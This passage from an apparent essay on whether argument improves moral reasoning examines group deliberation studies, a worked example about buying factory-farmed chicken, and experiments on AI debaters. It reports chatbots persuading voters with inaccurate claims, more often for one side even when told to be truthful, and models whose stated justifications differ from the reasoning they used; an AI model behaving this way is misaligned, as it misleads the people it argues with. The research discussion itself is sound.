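More persuasive arguments were therefore often less accurate, but apparently not because false claims are more convincing. After controlling for the number of claims a model made, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims made it more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." Instructing models to make things up provided only weak evidence for this, because it reduced accuracy by just 2.5 points.

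A more likely explanation is the number of claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o focused on facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, and it may have run out of true ones. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy isn't inevitable, though, because when the researchers trained open models of different sizes in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

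Inaccuracy can also favour one side. Lin and colleagues ran experiments in which chatbots moved voters towards the candidate the voters liked less. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a Nature commentary on these experiments, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that the chatbots got facts wrong more often when they supported right-wing positions. Nature Asia (2025) quotes their warning that this happened even when the researchers told the models to be truthful. If one debater makes more false claims than the other, a listener who can't check them may be misled about which side has the better case.

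In these conversations, only the person being persuaded could challenge such claims, and few people can check 25 claims in nine minutes, the average length of a conversation. They would also face a skilled persuader, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that current AI systems change political attitudes more than expert human persuaders do. The AI systems in these experiments argued without opposition, so the results don't show whether a second, opposing AI system would protect the listener.

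### Arguing with an AI system compared with thinking alone

No experiment appears to compare a two-sided AI debate with solitary reflection and measure a moral outcome. The closest is *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), in which 527 Americans argued about political issues such as postal voting and oil drilling, either with a chatbot that took the other side or by writing an essay alone. Some had to defend their own view and others the opposing one. The study measured people's feelings about those who disagreed, their understanding of the other side, and how far their own opinions moved.

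Among people who defended their own view, those who argued with the chatbot understood the other side considerably better than those who wrote an essay (d = 0.74), and their opinions moved further towards it (d = 0.43). The argumentative theory would predict this. But among people who had to defend the opposing view, the essay writers understood the other side better (d = 0.53). Finding arguments for the other side yourself may have some of the same effect as arguing with an opponent.

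The chatbot had no clear advantage on average across the two tasks. Only 58 people wrote essays, so the comparisons are imprecise. Writing an essay for an assigned side is also a poor stand-in for reflection, because a person who is reflecting is free to consider both sides.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, used a better version of solitary reflection as a comparison, but their AI system asked questions instead of arguing. They gave 1,173 Americans a short briefing on a policy, such as police use of facial recognition. Some people then talked for seven minutes to the AI system, which asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others spent the seven minutes answering much the same questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy in groups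 of three.

The main outcome was the quality of reasons and respect for other views in the discussion. An average group that had talked to the AI system did better than about 62 per cent of the groups that had watched the video (d = 0.31), and it outperformed the groups that had reflected in writing by nearly as much (d = 0.27). Written reflection therefore helped little on average, though it did help the best-prepared people. The AI system mainly helped groups whose members disagreed. People who had used it also reported more empathy for opponents and a better understanding of those opponents' reasoning.

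Google's Gemma 4 both asked the questions and scored the discussions, so people may have picked up a style that it rates highly. Its scores agreed well with another model's and with human ratings of 108 messages. People who had talked to the AI system tended to change their opinions before the group discussion, while the others changed theirs afterwards. A few questions from a neutral partner seem to have prompted some of the rethinking that otherwise came from group discussion.

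## Whether the case for argument carries over to moral questions

Because researchers have no answer key for moral questions, the hope that argument helps moral reflection depends on an inference from problems whose answers they do know:

1. On problems with provable answers, people do much better after arguing with others.
2. They do better because listeners accept good arguments more readily than bad ones.
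3. Listeners do the same when the argument is about a moral question.
4. On moral questions, good arguments tend to lead to better views.
5. So arguing with others tends to improve people's moral views.

The group experiments support the first step well but don't fully establish the second, because the good argument in a logic puzzle is also a proof, and listeners who responded only to proofs would behave in the same way. Discussion also brought people's estimates of elevators and World Cup goals closer to the correct figures, which nobody could prove, and this gives the second step some support. Evidence for the third step is mixed. Few people changed their minds about fracking or drone strikes after reading reasons against their view, though this doesn't show that they judged the reasons badly. The fourth step is a claim about morality, and no experiment can test it without a way to tell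 which moral answers are correct.

Mercier has stated the inference very generally, writing that more debate and conflict between opinions leads to better outcomes. Mercier and Landemore are more cautious. They think the results on logic problems carry over "partially" to political questions, such as whether to raise the retirement age, and that the theory makes predictions about any question with better and worse answers, including moral ones. They suggest using economic growth and unemployment as rough signs of whether a government chose well. But these figures only measure whether a policy worked, and people who agree about that can still disagree about whether it was fair to make older workers wait for their pensions.

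### An argument about chicken

Suppose Nadia and Will share a flat and do their shopping together. Will likes to buy factory-farmed chicken, and Nadia thinks this is wrong. She argues as follows:

1. Chickens on factory farms suffer.
2. It is wrong to make animals suffer without a good enough reason.
3. Cheap, tasty food is not a good enough reason.
4. So it is wrong to buy factory-farmed chicken.

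She supports the second premise by asking Will whether he would accept the same treatment of dogs. The table shows whether each part of her case meets Laughlin and Ellis's four conditions for demonstrability.

| Part of the argument | Do they share the concepts? | Do they have the information? | Could Will recognise the right answer? | Could Nadia show it to him? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens suffer | Mostly | If they look it up | If he trusts the source | Often |
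| The conclusion follows | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Will's views on dogs and chickens conflict | Mostly | Yes | Yes, but not which view to give up | Only the conflict |
| The suffering outweighs the benefits | No | No amount would be enough | No | No |

Nadia and Will would probably agree about most of what counts as evidence on the facts. For example, if lame birds eat more of a feed containing a painkiller than healthy birds do, that is a reason to think lameness hurts them. But Will can't check such research, so he has to decide whom to believe. In *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, Mercier and Sperber describe two friends who disagree about climate change because they trust different experts. When one friend can't answer an argument, he can reasonably assume that his experts could. Will might likewise assume that a vet who works for the poultry industry could answer Nadia.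 He also has a motive to doubt her, because people who want to keep eating meat tend to find reasons to believe that farm animals don't suffer, as Kumar and May note. Still, argument can help with facts like these. Rahman and colleagues found that AI debate made both sceptics and other people more accurate about COVID-19, although few of these people could have checked the science themselves.

The logic is easier to check, and here Will can correct Nadia. Her second premise is about making animals suffer, but the farmer does that, not Will, and the supermarket might order just as many chickens if Will bought lentils. The conclusion doesn't follow until Nadia adds a premise that connects buying with suffering. She might say that purchases affect how many birds farmers raise. Suppose the supermarket orders chickens in batches of 1,000, and one purchase in 1,000 leads it to order another batch.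 Then each purchase has a 1/1,000 chance of adding 1,000 birds, which is one bird on average.

With the logic repaired, part of the moral dispute is now a question about how supermarkets order food. But a person can accept that an argument is valid and still reject its conclusion. If Will is more certain that buying chicken is fine than that Nadia's premises are all true, he can use the same logic to conclude that at least one of them is false.

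### Would you accept this for dogs?

Nadia's question about dogs is an example of what Kumar and May call consistency reasoning, in which people apply their judgment of one case to another unless they can find a morally relevant difference. Kumar and May think it usually happens between people. In their example, a friend who knows you love dogs compares factory farming to dog fighting. You reply that dogs are intelligent, and she tells you a story about how intelligent pigs are.

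Chickens are a harder case because Will may say that they really are less intelligent than dogs. Nadia can then ask whether he would accept treating an unusually stupid dog the same way. If he says no, he isn't relying on the difference in intelligence. He can see this from his own answers, without any outside information.

Nadia can't prove which of his views Will should change. He could stop buying chicken, decide that cruelty to dogs is acceptable, or say that people owe more to dogs than to chickens because they bred dogs as companions. Whether companionship is a morally relevant difference is itself a moral question.

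Experiments with two well-known dilemmas illustrate the problem. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think it is permissible to pull a switch that diverts the trolley towards one person, but wrong to push someone in front of it. When people consider the push first and judge it wrong, they become more likely to say that pulling the switch is wrong too. Psychologists often call this an irrational effect of order. Kumar and May think people are probably trying to be consistent, which seems plausible. But if so, they become consistent by giving up the common judgment about the switch, and they do so because they happened to see the push first.

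### Weighing the birds against the shoppers

Even if Will accepts everything so far, he and Nadia still have to decide whether cheap food is a good enough reason. Let B be the benefit to people, S the amount the birds suffer, and w the weight that a unit of a chicken's suffering should have compared with a unit of human benefit. One simple view is that buying the chicken is acceptable if

B > w × S

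Suppose they agree that B is 10 and S is 100, in invented units. Nadia thinks w is 0.5, so she compares 10 with 50 and concludes that buying is wrong. Will thinks w is 0.01, so he compares 10 with 1 and sees no problem.

New facts might still lead them to agree about the chicken. If they learned that the birds suffer twenty times as much as they had thought, S would be 2,000, and even Will's figure would give 20, which is more than the benefit. They would still disagree about w. But if S is 100, they can agree on every fact and still disagree about what to buy. Someone who thinks animals have rights would reject the formula, because on that view no amount of cheap food could make up for the suffering.

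Nadia and Will have no agreed system for choosing w, just as the hospital committee had none for ranking its two patients. A group discussing the question therefore couldn't rely on "truth wins".

### How much carries over?

An optimist could reply that people don't need a proof to make progress. Will presumably has some reason for giving chickens so little weight, and Nadia can test it. If he says that chickens can't plan for the future, she can point out that newborn babies can't either. If he says that only humans matter morally, she can ask why he objects to cruelty to dogs. If there is a truth about how much chickens matter, a false view should run into problems like these more often than a true one. Critics could then make it steadily harder to defend, even if no single objection refuted it. *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics* similarly predicts that when people who disagree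 care above all about getting things right, argument should lead them to change their minds "for the best".

For this to work, though, there must be a right answer, and people must be able to tell when they are getting closer to it. The Obelisk in Buenos Aires has a definite number of steps inside, but a sensible objection still moved one group's estimate further from it. Guesses about elevators carried some information about the truth, since most people have been in tall buildings. The optimist has to show that moral intuitions carry information about moral truth in a similar way. Philosophers have defended this, but nobody can check it the way Mercier and Claidière checked the guesses, by comparing them with the real figure.

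The argumentative theory itself also gives grounds for pessimism. If people judge arguments by intuition, as Mercier and Sperber hold, Nadia's best argument may seem weak to Will even though he has made no mistake. Pérez Zafrilla (2016), in *Is Deliberative Democracy an adaptive political theory?*, similarly argues against Mercier that people judge arguments by the beliefs and values they already have, and can't step outside these to check whether they are correct. He even denies that looking for arguments for what you believe is biased, since those are the arguments you have reason to think are good. If this is right, there may be no conclusion on which people with different basic values would converge, while people with the same values will converge on whatever those values imply.

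But judgments about logic also rest on intuition, and groups agree about the four cards because their members' intuitions match. Whether the case for argument carries over to moral questions therefore depends on how much people's moral intuitions overlap, and they overlap a good deal. Liberals and conservatives both accept harm and unfairness as reasons against something, and Eriksson and colleagues relied on this to predict changes in American opinion.

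A single person's intuitions can also conflict, and an argument can change that person's view by pointing out the conflict. Kumar and May describe a study in which people strongly agreed that, in matters of life and death, one should do whatever saves the most lives. They became less sure after reading about killing one person so that his organs could save five patients, though nobody had given them a new value. The pessimist's case is therefore strongest for disagreements that remain after people have considered all their own intuitions, and nobody knows how common such disagreements are.

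A position between these two views is that argument improves the parts of moral thinking that people can check, namely facts, logic and consistency. It fits the chicken example well and doesn't require anyone to decide whether moral truths exist. Kumar and May, who are optimistic about moral reasoning, avoid that issue by relying on cases that most philosophers would count as progress, such as the decline of prejudice. They think consistency reasoning helped gay people win acceptance. Many people discovered that a friend or relative they already admired was gay. If nothing was wrong with that person, they could hardly go on believing that something was wrong with gay strangers. Kumar and May cite research showing that anti-gay bias fell by 33 per cent in about a decade, though they acknowledge that reasoning was only one of the causes.

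Relying on agreed cases of progress works less well for ongoing disputes. Kumar and May's list also includes reducing animal suffering. Will could agree that less suffering is better and still deny that it is worth paying twice as much for dinner. If he gave up chicken, we could say his judgment had improved only by assuming that Nadia was right. Correcting the parts of a judgment that people can check might not improve the whole either, for example if Will resolved his inconsistency by no longer caring about dogs.

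### Agreement as the standard

Habermas offers a different way to assess moral answers when the right ones aren't known. On his view, a moral rule is valid if everyone it affects could agree to it in a fair discussion, where people take part as equals, are sincere, and are moved only by the better argument. This defines what makes an answer right without requiring us to know the answer in advance. Researchers could then examine whether a discussion was fair, which is often easier to observe than whether its conclusion was true.

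Pérez Zafrilla draws on Habermas to argue that Mercier has misunderstood moral discussion. He reads Mercier as claiming that people argue to protect their reputation, which would give them no reason to criticise a custom that everyone around them accepts. Pérez Zafrilla objects that people in a moral discussion are supposed to be looking for what is just, which is not the same as what their group approves of.

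This goes too far as a criticism of Mercier, because people's motives for using an ability can differ from its evolutionary function. People may have evolved to enjoy sweet food because it provided energy, but that isn't usually why they eat cake. Likewise, Nadia can argue out of concern for chickens even if the ability to argue evolved for other reasons. Still, Pérez Zafrilla's distinction matters for experiments that measure agreement. Three strangers who settle on a rating after two minutes have approved something together, but their discussion hardly meets Habermas's conditions.

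The chicken example raises a further difficulty, because the chickens are most affected and can't take part. Somebody has to speak for them, and the participants have to decide how much that person's objections should count, which is very close to the question Nadia and Will were trying to settle.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, a 2026 paper by Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert on whether AI systems can defend their moral judgments, describes a proposal for these systems to anticipate the objections of everyone affected, including those who are absent. They call this a "soft" version of Habermas's programme, because he wanted discussion with the actual people. They also cite research suggesting that current simulations don't represent people well enough on contested ethical questions.

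### Can anything stand in for the right answer?

Researchers who don't accept agreement as the standard need another sign that a person's moral judgment has improved. Mercier and Landemore note that researchers who study deliberation have used respect between participants, consensus, coherence between beliefs, and the quality of the outcome. Others have measured what people know, whether they can state the opposing case, and how stable their judgments are. These measures are all useful, but a person could do better on any of them while her moral judgment got worse.

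Making someone's moral views more consistent may not improve them, though consistency is the most tempting measure of moral improvement because philosophers value it and researchers can test it. A man might believe that animals don't matter at all and still be kind to his dog. If an argument made him consistent by persuading him to neglect the dog, most people would prefer him as he was.

Henselmans and colleagues developed a more demanding test based on how well an AI system can defend its view. One model identifies the type of argument the system has given and generates the critical questions for that type. If the system argues from consequences, for example, one question may be how likely they are. Two judge models then score whether the system's answers are believable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. The researchers tested nine models on 200 dilemmas without an obvious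 answer. The models scored well above the minimum on every measure, and the test detected defences that contradicted themselves or relied on false premises.

Both judges were among the nine models, which is a reason for caution, although they agreed 89.6 per cent of the time on whether a defence had failed. The test also has a more basic limitation by design. Because the researchers didn't want it to favour any moral theory, an argument from consequences and an argument from moral rules can both score highly, so Nadia and Will could both pass.

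Accurate information can also mislead when it covers only one side. Suppose Will reads ten accurate reports about how poor families depend on cheap chicken and how many people work on poultry farms, but nothing about the birds. He would have more true beliefs and fewer false ones, yet he might be further from a fair judgment. A test of knowledge would have to cover the facts that matter on both sides, and people who disagree about the moral question may also disagree about which facts those are.

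Asking people to state the other side's case seems to deal with this. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested something close to it with 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions. The organisers randomly assigned people to argue for or against motions on subjects such as immigration and climate change. After only 15 minutes of preparation, debaters were more likely to believe factual claims that helped their side and more confident that their side had the stronger case. The researchers measured this confidence by asking debaters how likely their side was to win in other rooms.

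After an hour of debate, people could list more arguments for the other side, but the gap between the two sides was about the same. Learning the opposing arguments therefore did little to undo the bias that came from having to argue against them. It may have done more where people had no assigned side to defend, since the differences that came from their own politics narrowed somewhat. A debater could also use what she learned to defend a bad position better.

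When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated their dilemmas, they found that many moral judgments change from week to week. Such judgments don't look well considered, but stability doesn't guarantee good judgment, since a fanatic's judgments may be perfectly stable. Henselmans and colleagues recorded whether each model kept to its position but left this out of their measure of quality, because changing your mind can be a proper response to a good objection. They cite the view that argument is pointless with someone who never commits to anything or who never gives way.

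Agreement can turn a slight initial error into complete certainty. *Voting, deliberation and truth* analyses a mathematical model of a group deciding whether a hypothesis is true. All members are equally reliable, and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If the majority is right in the first vote, everyone ends up certain of the truth. If the majority is wrong, everyone ends up certain of the falsehood. With five members who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the chance that at most two are right at first is

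0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ ≈ 0.32

So in about a third of such groups, everyone would end up in full agreement and fully confident of the wrong answer. Larger groups would do better, but only because the model assumes that each member starts out more likely to be right than wrong. Nobody can check that assumption for a moral question.

Using several of these measures together doesn't solve the problem, because they can all rise for the same bad reason. Members of a like-minded group who study one side of an issue may become better informed, more consistent, more settled and more united. Failing a test is usually more informative than passing it, because even passing every test shows only that a view lacks these particular faults. If Will's view depends on a false belief about chickens, or on a distinction he won't apply to dogs, he has a reason to reconsider it, whatever the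 moral truth is.

### What changes when the arguers are AI systems?

When Nadia argues with Will, he also knows whether she exaggerates, what she has to gain, whether she was right about other things, and whether she still eats chicken in private. Kumar and May point out that the sacrifices people make are often better evidence of what they believe than anything they say. If Nadia has given up her favourite meal, Will has reason to think she finds her own argument convincing. He doesn't have this evidence when an AI system makes the same argument, because the system has given up nothing.

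Mercier has argued that people are generally hard to fool because they are good at checking what others tell them. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, accepts this about human speakers but doubts that it holds for AI. A person who sounds sure and turns out to be wrong loses reputation, so a speaker's confidence is usually some evidence that she is right. Developers train AI systems to produce answers that people like, and people like fluent, confident answers whether or not they are true. Listeners still respond to fluency and confidence, and may imagine an expert behind the words. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) also suggests that AI text may not trigger the checks that people evolved for judging human speakers.

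These arguments are mainly theoretical, and Kubsch says researchers have yet to measure this kind of vigilance properly, especially when an AI system is confidently wrong. There is some evidence that people use poor cues. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) cites research in which adolescents and adults assessed AI with uneven care, often relying on how familiar or neutral it seemed. Someone who suspects that everyone with an opinion about meat has an agenda might therefore trust an AI system just because it appears to have none.

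Kubsch proposes judging the content of a claim and, when that is too difficult, checking it elsewhere or leaving the question open. This works reasonably well for the factual part of Nadia's argument, because Will can look for independent research on chickens. He could also ask a second AI system to criticise the first, but he would then have to decide whether to believe the critic. He has no outside source that could settle how to weigh animal interests against human ones.

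### An advocate who was told what to argue

In most AI debates, researchers assign each system its side, so a system's apparent conviction is no evidence that its side is right. If one system argues passionately that chickens matter and another argues just as passionately that they don't, Will learns only that both followed their instructions. The two sides may also be unequally matched. Carro and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed, and Schwardmann and colleagues found that human debaters scored higher when their beliefs matched their assigned side. On a moral question, which side wins may depend partly on what developers trained both systems to think.

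Experiments suggest that a dissenter's sincerity matters even when the arguments are the same. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives a first-person account of two experiments. In one, groups of four considered how much compensation an injured person should receive. The participants communicated by computer, and the researchers had written the other members' messages in advance. The participants all favoured a low sum. Some then faced a member who sincerely wanted a high one, while others read identical arguments from someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. Those who faced the sincere dissenter thought about both sides in a balanced way, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their own position.

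Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then found that a dissenter didn't help if people knew she had been asked to argue, even if they also knew she believed her position. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and again every dissenter used the same script. Only people who had faced a sincere dissenter whom no one had asked to argue came up with more solutions, and more creative ones. The article in Spirituality & Health suggests that this is because you can't persuade someone who is playing a part to change her position, so you treat the conversation differently.

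These experiments measured how people thought, and creative thinking isn't always correct. Devil's advocates did improve decisions in the hidden-profile experiment, where groups had to uncover facts that only some members knew. An assigned advocate may be good at bringing out missing information but worse at making people wonder whether they are wrong. If people react to AI systems in the same way, telling Will that a system is arguing for an assigned side might make him less willing to reconsider. Not telling him would mislead him about whether the dissent was sincere, and sincerity was what made dissent effective.

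An AI system might also give the conclusion it reached after considering the question, without being assigned a side. But the reasons it gives may not be the ones it used. Henselmans and colleagues compared models' reasoning before a verdict with the justification they gave afterwards. For every model they could compare, the two relied on different kinds of argument in at least 20 per cent of dilemmas. People also invent reasons afterwards, but others can later hold them to those reasons. Will may be unable to do that with a system he consults once.

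Whether this lack of sincerity matters depends on the purpose of the discussion. Mercier and Landemore say that two actors who recite a discussion from memory aren't deliberating, because neither is reasoning. But they accept that a person can deliberate alone by finding and fairly weighing arguments for both sides. Will could do this while reading an AI debate, whatever the debaters believe. Habermas's standard is stricter, since it concerns agreement between sincere participants. Pérez Zafrilla allows people to use arguments they don't believe when they are only trying to win support, as when an atheist politician offers religious reasons to Presbyterian voters. But he thinks citizens should give the reasons that really move them when they justify rules to one another. On this view, AI advocates might prepare people for a moral discussion but couldn't take their place in it.

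Sincerity matters least when the listener can check the point himself. If an AI system shows Will that Nadia's conclusion doesn't follow, or that he accepts treatment of chickens that he would never accept for dogs, he can verify this whether or not the argument is sincere. Sincerity matters most when he has to decide how much a chicken's suffering should count. If a friend whose judgment he respects has thought about this for years and disagrees with him, that gives him some reason to think again, which an advocate's assigned position would not.
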